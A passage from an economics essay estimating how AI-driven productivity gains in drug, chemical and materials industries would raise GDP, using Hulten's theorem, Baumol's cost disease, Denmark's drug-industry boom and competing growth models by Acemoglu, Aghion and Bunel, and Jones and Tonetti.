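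Economists often add that inputs must be free to adjust, meaning that workers and materials must already have settled where they are most valuable. As the example of the mill's workers showed, how easily they can move after a small improvement doesn't matter, though it does after a large one. Firms must also be able to adjust production smoothly, but starting a business or launching a product happens all at once. In Belgian data that Baqaee describes, manufacturers' unit costs fell by about 0.3% when the number of their suppliers, weighted by spending, rose by 1%. Under the theorem's assumptions, there should have been no effect. A new drug is more like a new supplier than a slightly better factory, so its first appearance may be worth more than its sales suggest.

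The formula also leaves out any extra investment that a productivity gain causes and any knowledge that other industries pick up for free. Its answer is therefore best treated as a starting point for an industry like drugs. The answer is roughly the right size, and each of the formula's failures suggests something to check.

### Doubling the productivity of drug companies

Take a country where drug sales are 2% of GDP and suppose that AI doubles the industry's productivity over ten years. A doubling is a 100% rise, so it is tempting to multiply 2% by 100%. But the formula only holds for small changes, and a big change has to go into it as a long series of small ones. The logarithm does that adding up:

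λ × ln(2) = 0.02 × 0.693 = 0.0139

Real GDP ends up about 1.4% higher, which adds 0.14 percentage points a year to growth over the decade. Growth then returns to its old rate unless drug productivity keeps rising.

The calculation assumes that drugs stay at 2% of GDP, which happens if buyers buy about 1% more for each 1% fall in price. If that held however cheap drugs became, a tenfold rise in productivity would raise GDP by 4.7%. To add a percentage point to growth in every year of the decade, the industry would have to become almost 150 times as productive.

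Even doubling the drug industry's productivity in ten years, which requires growth of 7.2% a year, would be a sharp break with the recent past. Output per hour in American drug factories was about 8% lower in 2025 than in 2017, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing*. That index covers only labour, and statisticians struggle to measure improvements in the drugs themselves, but it shows no sign that productivity is about to double.

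Faster laboratory work would not be enough either. In the Eli Lilly figures, a tenfold cut in the cost of all laboratory and animal stages lowered the cost of each approved drug by 29%. If research makes up a fifth of drug companies' spending, their total costs fall by about 6%, and at a weight of 2% this gives a one-time rise in GDP of roughly 0.12%. This estimate is probably too low, because companies would spend at least some of the saving on developing more drugs and the benefits would build up over the years, but getting from 6% to a doubling would take a great many extra drugs.

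### How big these industries are

The 2% figure is high for drug manufacturing in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sectoral Output for Manufacturing* series puts the industry's sales at about $220 billion in 2024, or 0.75% of GDP. The series excludes sales from one drug plant to another, which is right if you treat the industry as a single producer. Americans' retail spending on prescription drugs was much larger, at about $450 billion in 2023, or 1.6% of GDP, according to the official health accounts, but that includes imported drugs and the margins of wholesalers and pharmacies. If a factory in Ireland becomes more productive, the direct gain goes to Irish GDP, although American patients may benefit from a lower price.

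The chemical industry is bigger, with US sales, including drugs, of $865 billion in 2023 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or about 3.1% of GDP. "Basic materials" has no single official definition, but primary metals such as steel and aluminium are a reasonable example. US shipments of these metals are roughly $300 billion a year, according to Census Bureau surveys.

World figures come mostly from industry and are rougher. IQVIA, a health data company, estimated that the world spent about $1.6 trillion on medicines in 2023, at list prices before the discounts many buyers get. Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade body, put world chemical sales, excluding drugs, at €5.2 trillion that year. The world also made about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel, which would be worth around $1.3 trillion at $700 a tonne.

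| Industry | Annual sales | Share of GDP | Rise in GDP if productivity doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | | 2% | 1.4% |
| US drug manufacturing | $220bn | 0.75% | 0.5% |
| US chemicals, including drugs | $865bn | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| US primary metals | about $300bn | about 1% | 0.7% |
| World medicines | $1.6tn | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| World chemicals, without drugs | $5.6tn | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| World steel | about $1.3tn | 1.2% | 0.9% |

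The last column shows the total rise in the level of GDP, however long the doubling takes. If the doubling took ten years, the largest figure in the table, for world chemicals, would add a little under 0.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth. That would be a substantial gain, but it would require doubling productivity across the whole chemical industry, from fertiliser to paint.

### Denmark, where the weight is large

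Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the obesity drug Wegovy, increased its profit by 51% in 2023, to 83.7 billion kroner (about $12 billion), according to Zawya's *Danish economy gets boost from weight loss drug maker*. Denmark has only about six million people, so the boom was large enough to change the national growth rate. The figures below come from Statistics Denmark's *Medicinalindustri drivkraft bag høj BNP-vækst* (2026), whose title means "Drug industry the driving force behind high GDP growth".

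| Year | GDP growth | Points from the drug industry | Points from everything else | Drug industry's value added as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.1% | 2.0 | −0.9 | 6.5% |
| 2024 | 3.9% | 2.3 | 1.6 | 8.2% |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 1.1 | 2.4 | 8.7% |

Between 2019 and 2025, the drug industry doubled the average growth rate of a rich country. Total value added grew by 16.6%, or 2.6% a year, compared with 8.1%, or 1.3% a year, excluding the drug industry. In 2023, the rest of the economy shrank.

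The weighting explains most of this. From 2022 to 2025 labour productivity in the Danish drug industry rose by 57%, or about 16% a year, while in the rest of the economy it rose by 1.3% a year. The industry produced around 9% of total value added over the period. These are value-added figures, so the matching weights are value-added shares:

(0.09 × 16%) + (0.91 × 1.3%) ≈ 2.6% a year

Productivity in the whole economy actually rose by 3.1% a year. Some of the difference probably reflects people taking jobs at drug companies, where an hour of work produces far more than it does elsewhere. With the same 16% growth but a weight of 1%, the drug industry would have contributed less than 0.2 points a year, which few people would have noticed.

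Denmark is an imperfect test of what discovery does, though, because these contributions cover all growth in the industry's output, including growth from new factories and extra staff. TFP is only part of that. Komatsuzaki and Jiang, writing for the International Monetary Fund, also note that the growth they study relies substantially on foreign production, which can count towards Danish GDP when a Danish company owns the goods. And while output soared, employment grew by about 8% between 2019 and 2025, whether or not the drug industry is included.

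The growth figures have also been revised substantially. Statistics Denmark first reported growth of 1.9% for 2023, all of it from drugs. It later raised the figure to 2.5%, then cut it to 0.6% in *Lav vækst i dansk økonomi uden medicinalindustri* (2025), and now puts it at 1.1%. The *Revisionsnotat for juniversion 2025* (2026), the agency's note on the latest revisions, attributes the change to 1.1% largely to a more detailed weighting of prices. Revisions this large make the drug industry's exact contribution in any one year uncertain, but its role has remained large after each of them.

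An industry must also keep growing to keep contributing to GDP growth. In Denmark, other industries together added more to growth in 2025 than the drug industry did, for the first time since 2021. The drug industry then contributed a lot to growth in the first quarter of 2026 and very little in the second, when GDP rose by 0.3%, according to Statistics Denmark's *Afdæmpet vækst i dansk økonomi i 2. kvartal* (2026).

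Few other countries could get as much growth from drugs as Denmark has. Denmark's drug industry is large relative to its economy because it sells to the whole world, but the world as a whole has no outside market to sell to. Between 2023 and 2025 the industry's annual value added rose by 90 billion kroner, or about $13 billion. That is 3% of Danish GDP but would be only about 0.04% of American GDP. If AI leads to several drugs as successful as Ozempic, a few small countries may grow very fast while world GDP growth barely changes.

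### The same formula for AI in general

An industry can have a large weight because a country specialises in it. A technology can have one because it affects work in every industry. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies Hulten's theorem to tasks such as answering customers or drafting reports, wherever people do them. The rise in TFP is then the share of GDP in the tasks that AI takes on or helps with, multiplied by the average saving on those tasks. Each of these is itself the product of two numbers:

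TFP gain = (share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those where AI pays) × (saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs)

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel use the same formula and get a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's online tool, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, compares the inputs and lets readers try their own assumptions.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
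|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 10 |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the weight, which is 4.6% of GDP for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. The other two give the saving on each affected task, which is 14% for Acemoglu and 23% for Aghion and Bunel. So the two estimates differ by a factor of 6.5 on how much of the economy AI will affect, but by a factor of only 1.6 on how much it helps where people use it.

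The threefold difference in exposure comes from different ways of classifying work. Acemoglu's 20% is based on a study of whether a language model could greatly reduce the time each task in a job takes. Aghion and Bunel take their 60% from a study of the abilities that jobs require. The 60% is a share of tasks, and they assume that the share of GDP is similar, which is reasonable unless the exposed tasks cluster in a few industries.

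Both estimates of the share of tasks where AI is cost-effective start from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. The study found that replacing people would save money in only 23% of suitable tasks at the prices of the time. Acemoglu keeps that number for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes AI won't get any cheaper. They instead assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% within ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80%. Aghion and Bunel's argument is stronger, because the price of using a language model of a given ability has fallen by far more than 22% a year since they wrote, though the cost of reorganising a business around it has not.

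The estimates of savings come from early experiments with generative AI. Acemoglu averages a study of professional writing tasks, which found a 40% gain, with one of customer service staff, which found 14%. Aghion and Bunel use 25% for customer service, because the gain grew as staff got used to the tool, and add a study in which programmers gained 56%. Acemoglu leaves that study out because its task was so narrow. He also thinks his own 0.66% is probably too high, since the early studies tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks brings his figure closer to 0.55%. But all these experiments used tools from 2023 or earlier, and current models can complete tasks that those tools couldn't attempt.

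Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by putting the lowest and highest plausible values into the formula. *Miracle or Myth*, an OECD study that models how industries buy from one another, estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points. Neither range is much use for judging the effect of AI breakthroughs in drugs or materials. Aghion and Bunel note that theirs covers only the production of goods and services, not AI's help in producing new ideas. They mention AlphaFold and GNoME as examples of such help but decline to quantify it.

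More recently, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios running to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI affects 20% of tasks and people use it for a fifth of that work. In the extreme scenario, it affects 50% of tasks and people use it for three-fifths of that work. By the Stone Center's conversion, TFP rises by 0.12 points a year in the modest scenario and by 2.1 in the extreme one. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest in more capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15% a year by 2030.

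Hulten's theorem therefore allows very fast growth if AI takes over a large part of all paid work, because the gains then carry a large weight in total output. Faster research has a much smaller effect in the same model. Even in the extreme scenario, it raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, partly because physical tasks still slow research down. Korinek and colleagues regard this as a lower bound because their model leaves out some ways research and automation could speed each other up.

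The weights also change in their model, because tasks that AI makes cheaper take up a smaller share of spending. Multiplying the four inputs of the extreme scenario gives a TFP gain of 14.4% by 2030, while the full model, which accounts for this shift, gives 13.4%.

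## How falling prices and slow industries hold back total growth

Doubling drug companies' productivity raises GDP by about 1.4% if people keep spending 2% of their income on drugs however cheap drugs become. But they might well spend a smaller share, since somebody who needs one course of antibiotics doesn't buy ten when the price falls by 90%. As people spend less on a cheaper product, its weight in GDP shrinks and each further improvement adds less to growth. More of their spending then goes on things that have hardly improved.

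The American economist William Baumol worked out the consequences in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). His best-known example is live music. Four musicians need as long to play a Mozart quartet as they did in Mozart's lifetime, but their pay has risen enormously because they would otherwise have left for industries where productivity and wages were rising. Concerts have therefore become expensive compared with shirts and lamps. As other industries improve, the slowly improving ones become more expensive and take a larger share of spending, which slows overall growth. Economists call this the cost disease, or Baumol effect.

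### An economy of houses and code

Dominic Coey (2025) explains the argument with an imaginary economy that makes only houses and computer code. Suppose it has 100 workers. At first, each can build one house or write one unit of code a year. Coders become more productive over time, but builders don't. People want one unit of code with each house and have no use for any extra.

At first 50 people build houses and 50 write code, so the economy produces 50 pairs of one house and one unit of code. Then output per coder doubles. If everyone stayed in the same job, there would be 100 units of code for 50 houses, and half the code would be useless. Instead, about 17 coders become builders, and the economy makes 67 pairs, a gain of 33%. The next doubling takes it to 80 pairs, a gain of 20%, and the one after that to 89, a gain of 11%. Output can approach 100 pairs but never reach it, because building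 100 houses would leave nobody to write the code. If output per coder keeps doubling every ten years, total growth still falls from 2.9% a year in the first decade to 0.3% in the fifth.

Prices lead to the same result. Builders and coders must earn the same wage, or people would switch jobs. When a coder writes twice as much for that wage, code becomes half as expensive relative to houses, and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Growth in the whole economy is a weighted average:

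total growth = (code's share of spending × growth in output per coder) + (houses' share × 0%)

Code's share falls towards zero, so total growth does too.

Baumol's original argument also assumed the extreme case in which people consume the two goods in fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution measures how far people depart from those proportions when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative price of code makes people buy about 5% more code per house. Spending on code still shrinks relative to spending on houses, because the quantity rises by less than the price falls. This happens at any elasticity below one, and Coey notes that all workers then gradually move to the slow industry.

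### Why the choice of prices matters

The table shows the same 100 workers when the elasticity is 0.5. Code and houses each start with half of spending, and real GDP starts at 100.

| Output per coder | Houses | Code | Code's share of spending | Real GDP | Value at the original prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 76 | 240 | 24% | 231 | 316 |
| 100 | 91 | 909 | 9% | 331 | 1,000 |
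| 10,000 | 99 | 9,901 | 1% | 392 | 10,000 |

The amount of code now grows almost 200-fold, which takes about 97 years if output per coder rises by 10% a year. Over that time, real GDP growth falls from 5% a year to 0.1%.

The last column always counts a unit of code at its original price, which equaled the price of a house. On that measure, the economy grows about 5% a year forever. But by the bottom row, a unit of code costs one ten-thousandth as much as a house, and people value one more unit at no more than that. The real GDP column is chain-weighted, so it counts each year's extra code at roughly that year's price. A product can therefore become more plentiful every year and eventually add almost nothing to measured growth.

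Coey warns against concluding from slow growth that AI hasn't transformed the economy. He is right, since people in the bottom row are almost four times as rich as they were at the start, even though their economy now barely grows. But real GDP in this example never passes 400, however much code they write. The limit is that high only because people initially spent half their income on code.

The gain also showed up in real GDP, mostly in the years when code was still a large part of spending. Coey acknowledges in a footnote that accumulated growth can track living standards accurately if people divide their spending the same way at every income level. He adds that real economies can depart from this condition, and that statisticians may miss quality improvements and new products.

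### The most that a 2% industry can add

Now replace code with drugs, which start with 2% of spending instead of half. Baqaee and Farhi give formulas for two extreme cases. Call the industry's initial share λ, the elasticity θ, and the number of times more productive it becomes A. If workers and other inputs have to stay where they are, GDP is multiplied by:

[(1 − λ) + λ × A^((θ − 1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ − 1))

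If labour is the only input and can move freely, GDP is multiplied by:

[(1 − λ) + λ × A^(θ − 1)]^(1/(θ − 1))

With a share of 2% and an elasticity of 0.5, these become 1 / (0.98 + 0.02/A) and 1 / (0.98 + 0.02/√A)². The table compares them with the gain if the weight stayed at 2%.

| Rise in drug productivity | Inputs held in place | Labour free to move | Constant 2% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
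| Tenfold | 1.8% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Hundredfold | 2.0% | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| Infinite | 2.0% | 4.1% | No limit |

The constant weight is a reasonable approximation for a doubling of productivity, but it can overstate the effect of a tenfold gain by more than half. If drug companies became infinitely productive over ten years and workers could move to other industries, annual growth would be about 0.4 percentage points higher in that decade, and drugs could add nothing more afterwards.

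The 4.1% ceiling comes from two roughly equal gains. People get all the drugs they could want, which is worth about 2% of GDP. The 2% of workers who used to make drugs move to other jobs, which adds about another 2%. If inputs can't move to other industries, the economy gets only the first gain.

The ceiling on the GDP gain depends heavily on the elasticity. With labour free to move, the ceiling is 2.0% at an elasticity of zero and 22% at 0.9, and there is no ceiling at one. But an economy would need enormous productivity gains to get near the higher ceilings. At an elasticity of 0.9, a tenfold productivity gain in an industry that makes up 2% of the economy raises GDP by only 4.2%. In this model, the same gain can't add more than 4.7% unless the elasticity is above one.

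### Infinite software

Charles Jones's claim that an infinite supply of software would make the United States just 2% richer is the case with inputs held in place. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a simple formula for it. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and the elasticity between tasks is σ, output is multiplied by:

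(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With s at 2% and an elasticity σ of 0.5, the gain is 2.0%. Jones and Tonetti think 0.3 is more realistic, which lowers the gain to 0.9%. With an elasticity of 0.75, the gain would be about 6%.

They also apply the formula to all the work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they put at half of labour's two-thirds share of GDP, or a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in this work raises output by 19% at an elasticity of 0.3, by 50% at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its old level at 0.75. Whether AI causes a modest boom or a transformation therefore depends on the elasticity, whereas the gain from a small industry like software is small throughout this range.

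Recent US data suggest that Jones's software example is too pessimistic. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, estimate that software products and software research contributed half of the 2% annual growth in US business labour productivity from 2017 to 2024. That is about 7% over seven years, well above the one-time gain of 2% in Jones's example. The two results can both be right, because Jones makes software infinitely good only at the tasks it already does, while real software keeps taking over new tasks and companies keep investing in more of it. Software's current share of GDP is therefore a poor guide to how much a program that can do an accountant's job might add.

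### Why losses count for more than gains

By the same arithmetic, a shortage lowers GDP much more than an equally large improvement raises it. With inputs held in place and an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold rise in productivity in an industry that makes up 2% of GDP raises GDP by 1.8%, but a fall to a tenth of the old level lowers it by 15%. Each 1% loss in productivity raises the industry's weight by about 1%, because the price rises faster than the quantity falls, so the next loss does more damage. Gains lower the industry's weight, so each further gain adds less to GDP.

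Baqaee and Farhi's comparison of electricity with Walmart follows this logic, and their simulations of the US economy show a similar contrast between oil and gas extraction and retail trade. A large fall in oil and gas productivity hurts total output much more than the same fall in retail, but an equally large improvement helps less than it would in retail. This is because nearly every industry uses energy and can't easily replace it. Oil producers also buy few materials from other industries, so sending them more supplies does little to make up a shortage.

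The oil shocks of the 1970s did about 2.6 times as much damage as oil's original weight implies. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that world oil production had fallen 13% below trend by 1980. Because the rising price increased oil's weight, they multiply that fall by 4.7%, the average of the weights before and after the shocks, instead of the original 1.8%.

A productivity loss in one industry reduces GDP less if workers can move, because some of them go to the industry that is falling behind and make up part of the shortage. The fall to a tenth of the old productivity then reduces GDP by 8% instead of 15%. Baqaee and Farhi find that this movement prevents the most extreme losses even when people need goods in almost fixed proportions.

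The first few effective treatments for a disease are worth far more than the next few, which people can easily overlook when they guess the value of a new drug. Losing all antibiotics would be a catastrophe, but having ten times as many wouldn't necessarily bring an equally large benefit.

### How much the drag has cost so far

Baqaee and Farhi also find that US TFP rose by 68% between 1948 and 2014, but would have risen by 87% if every industry had improved just as it did while keeping its 1948 weight. Spread over 66 years, the gap is at most 0.3 percentage points a year. Falling prices account for only part of it, because people also buy more services as they get richer, and productivity in many services grows slowly.

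In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), the Yale economist William Nordhaus found clear signs of Baumol's cost disease in data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Industries with slow productivity growth became relatively expensive, and their real output grew more slowly than that of other industries. Their share of spending still grew, which lowered overall productivity growth.

The drag may be milder in future. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi agree that it reduced past growth considerably in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (2024). But they separate services with fast productivity growth from those with slow growth and find that the two are substitutes. As the fast-improving services become cheaper, people switch towards them, so the slow ones don't come to dominate the economy. Their model predicts a smaller slowdown than in the past.

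This forecast depends on people continuing to substitute between services as they have before. Overall, the evidence suggests that cost disease lowers annual growth by tenths of a percentage point. That is small compared with the growth some people expect from general automation, but similar to the annual growth that an industry making up 2% of the economy could add by improving tenfold over a decade.

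### The OECD's forecast with uneven gains

*Miracle or Myth* includes cost disease in a forecast of AI's effect on productivity. Its model adds the direct gain in each industry to the benefit for other industries that buy that industry's products, then subtracts a loss if industries with little improvement become a larger part of GDP. The direct gain is the productivity increase on tasks where people use AI, multiplied by the share of tasks AI can help with and the share of businesses that adopt it. In the faster scenario, the increase on those tasks is 30% and adoption is 40%, so productivity in an industry where AI can help with half of all tasks rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%, over ten years.

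In this model, the cost disease is worst when AI's gains go mostly to a few industries such as finance and information technology, customers don't want much more of what those industries sell, and workers and capital can't move elsewhere. In another *Miracle or Myth* scenario, productivity on AI-assisted tasks doubles in the three most exposed industries and rises by only 14% elsewhere. A further scenario combines AI with robots, which also improve manual work. Adding robots does more for total growth because they raise productivity in the industries that would otherwise hold growth back.

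*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), a newer version covering 65 American industries, estimates that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. It finds that the cost disease stays small if demand is elastic enough or if workers and capital can move freely.

Letting workers move into slow industries helps total growth, even though that movement is how the disease spreads. Filippucci and colleagues work through this puzzle in the *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, and the economy of houses and code shows why it happens. Suppose output per coder rises a hundredfold at an elasticity of 0.5, but nobody can change jobs. The economy makes 5,000 units of code and still only 50 houses. At the original prices, this output is worth 5,050, about five times as much as when workers can move.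 But code is now so plentiful that it accounts for only 1% of spending, and real GDP reaches just 198. If workers can move, 41 coders become builders and real GDP reaches 331. If they can't, those 41 stay in the industry with the fastest productivity growth, but hardly anyone wants more of what they make.

Many workers can change jobs within ten years, so the case in which nobody moves is probably too pessimistic. But some will still find it hard to switch. A chemist whose laboratory needs fewer people can't quickly become a nurse, even if hospitals are short of nurses.

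### When people are the weak link

Cost disease can limit the gains from AI across the whole economy as well as in a single industry. In Jones and Tonetti's model, producing anything requires many essential tasks. If the economy had unlimited amounts of every task but one, total output would depend on how much of that last task it could do. Their elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, which means that doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another, so these weak links severely limit output.

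Either a person or a machine can do each task, and companies use whichever is cheaper. A company replaces a worker when the machine costs the same, so it gains nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

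If machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, growth soon slows because the tasks still left to people limit output, a problem known as the cost disease. Continued growth has depended on automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if no new tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023.

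The estimates depend on a rough measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. An error that large would invalidate the 87% figure, though the general argument could still hold.

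In May 2026, Charles Jones presented updated projections from a model with a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. If machines keep improving at their usual pace, growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.6% by 2075, and income in 2060 is about 15% higher than it would have been with steady growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth jumps to 4.7% immediately, passes 7% by 2030 and reaches 13% by 2040.

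Growth after that depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If they do, growth explodes, and in the faster simulation income becomes infinite before 2060. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. In the slower simulation, nobody could tell these two paths apart for about 75 years.

Jones and Tonetti suggest that some jobs will need people for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, or looking after a patient with dementia overnight. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and argues that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to reflect recent progress in general-purpose AI. Bayesian Investor adds that Jones and Tonetti now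 use an even lower elasticity, 0.2, but that this number stops mattering once human labour no longer limits growth. Energy or some other physical limit would then hold growth back.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises the model's structure. The model assumes that new ideas improve productivity across all tasks, whereas real companies would have a strong incentive to direct research at whatever was holding them back. It also has no separate category for AI systems that work like extra employees, and it doesn't distinguish ideas that improve AI from other ideas. Coey accepts that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

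The critics have a good case on office work, where AI can already complete much longer tasks than it could at the end of the period the data cover. Their case is weaker on physical work, because general-purpose robots would have to improve very quickly. But this dispute over timing matters less for AI that only discovers drugs and materials. Even if it became extraordinarily good at that, people would still have to rewire buildings and run kindergarten classes. Jones and Tonetti's prediction of slow growth may therefore be a good description of what happens when AI improves only a few fields, even if it is a poor forecast for AI as a whole.

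### When demand is elastic

If the elasticity is above one, products instead take a larger share of spending as they get cheaper, and each improvement adds more to growth than the one before. At an elasticity of 2, with labour free to move, a tenfold gain in an industry that makes up 2% of the economy raises GDP by 18% and the industry's share to 17%.

Denmark's drug industry took a growing share of GDP while its productivity was rising very quickly. New products explain much of this, but exports also helped, because Danish companies could sell more without persuading Danes to take more medicine. Companies can also grow by taking customers from others in their industry. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms in the same industry are mostly substitutes, while whole industries are mostly complements. A better drug can therefore make one company much bigger without increasing total spending on drugs.

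Historical evidence suggests that most industries have an elasticity below one. American computer makers raised their TFP by about 800% between 1995 and 2007, according to *Miracle or Myth*, while their share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. That is a small fall for such a large improvement, which suggests that the elasticity for computers was close to one, the level at which their share would have held steady.

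### When a fast industry replaces a slow one

Elasticities can also change, since the less a slow industry improves, the more an inventor can earn by replacing it. Coey points out that Baumol's example of the string quartet is partly out of date, because most people who listen to one now hear a recording. Baumol accepted in 1967 that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance. But some concertgoers will always want live musicians, so recordings cannot fully replace concerts.

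Drugs have already replaced some very labour-intensive care. Before antibiotics, tuberculosis patients could spend months or years in a sanatorium. Once effective drugs arrived in the 1940s and 1950s, most sanatoria closed or were converted to other uses.

This kind of substitution can considerably raise the maximum that drugs could add to GDP. Suppose people spend 2% of their income on drugs and 6% on hospital care, and only drugs become ten times more productive. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 everywhere and labour can move, GDP rises by 2.8%, as before. If drugs can instead replace hospital care with an elasticity of 2, while the elasticity between health care and everything else stays at 0.5, GDP rises by 7.5%. The maximum gain, however productive drugs become, rises from 4.1% to 18%, because cheap drugs can now replace hospital care, on which people initially spend three times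 as much.

Many new drugs don't replace hospital care, however. Cancer patients who take them often still have surgery and scans, and a patient who lives longer may need more nursing.

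## How a discovery in one industry can raise output in others

Cheap drugs can replace some hospital care, but a new material can change many more industries. Steel went into railways, ships and skyscrapers, and silicon chips now go into almost every electrical device. Even when an industry's discovery spreads this widely, that industry's sales as a share of GDP already reflect much of the benefit to its customers.

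### Benefits the sales share already includes

If steelmakers cut their costs by $1 million and pass on the whole saving, carmakers pay $1 million less for steel. If carmakers pass that on too, drivers pay $1 million less for cars. The saving appears in three sets of accounts, but the country has gained only $1 million. Hulten's theorem multiplies an industry's productivity gain by its sales share. The result already includes the benefit to carmakers, so adding that benefit separately would count it twice.

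A forecast can still be wrong if it mismeasures the improvement. Chemical plants spend far less on catalysts, which speed up reactions, than on energy and raw materials. Suppose catalyst sales are 0.03% of world GDP, and a new catalyst costs the same as the old one but makes chemicals 2% cheaper to produce. World chemical sales are about 5.3% of GDP, so the gain is roughly 0.1% of GDP. A forecaster who looked only at catalyst sales and guessed that catalysts had become twice as good would get 0.02%. That estimate is too low because a catalyst's quality depends on how much money it saves, and by that measure the new one is far more than twice as good.

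The sales share leaves out some benefits: knowledge that other companies use without paying for it, the first appearance of a new kind of product, and later growth from extra investment.

### Free knowledge and new products

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) gives the example of a drug company that develops a new treatment and a competitor that studies it and makes a better one. The first company earns money from its own drug but nothing for what its competitor learned from it. That knowledge is a spillover, a benefit to someone who didn't pay for it.

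Knowledge from one field can also be useful in a distant one. When the Hubble Space Telescope's first images came back blurred, scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, and doctors later adopted the same algorithms for early screening, according to Bazzichi and colleagues. They also cite a study by Hill and Stein of AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. The study found that after the system's release, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those whose structures were already known. This is good evidence of a spillover from an AI tool, though the spillover stayed within biology.

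AI won't necessarily lead companies to connect distant fields more often. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, AI makes unusual combinations of ideas easier to find, but it also helps competitors, so a company has less time to profit from an invention before a better one replaces it. Under some conditions, once AI does more than a certain share of research tasks, companies switch to safer, more incremental projects.

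New products need a different calculation because they have no earlier sales to use as a weight. Economists often use a formula that Robert Feenstra developed in 1994. If a new product takes a share s of spending, and its elasticity of substitution with existing products is σ, buyers gain:

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)) − 1

A new product that takes 1% of spending is worth about 0.25% of income if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 5, and 2% if σ is 1.5. The fifth pill for psoriasis is like the high-elasticity product, since patients could easily take one of the other four, while the first effective treatment for a fatal disease is more like the low-elasticity one.

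These gains can be large for businesses too. Baqaee reports that changes of supplier can plausibly explain around half of Belgium's productivity growth between 2002 and 2018, because companies spent more on the suppliers they added than on those they dropped. This shows that a calculation using only existing suppliers' sales can miss large gains. It doesn't show that inventions caused half of the growth, since many of the added suppliers were presumably selling familiar goods to a new customer.

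### Gains that lead to more investment

If machines become cheaper or more productive, companies have a reason to buy more of them, and the extra machines raise output in later years. Ho, Lashkari and Sarte (2026), in *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?*, extend Hulten's theorem to include this. They split each industry's sales share into two parts:

sales share = extra consumption now + present value of extra consumption later

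Consumption rises later because people invest part of the initial gain. Once productivity has changed, any further effect on GDP comes from the extra capital. If companies end up with 1% more capital, and capital earns 35% of national income, GDP is about 0.35% higher.

The split varies enormously between industries. These are the model's figures for the US private economy, as percentages of GDP:

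| Sector | Sales share | Consumption now | Consumption later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable goods | 38.6 | 11.9 | 26.7 |
| Nondurable goods | 27.4 | 22.0 | 5.4 |
| Construction | 13.5 | 0.9 | 12.6 |
| Education and health | 8.5 | 8.3 | 0.2 |

Metals, batteries and machinery belong to the durable goods sector, and about 70% of that sector's weight comes from later consumption. Drugs belong to the nondurable goods sector, along with food, fuel and other chemicals, and that sector's figure is 20%. The figure is probably lower still for drugs alone, because patients take them and companies don't use them as production equipment.

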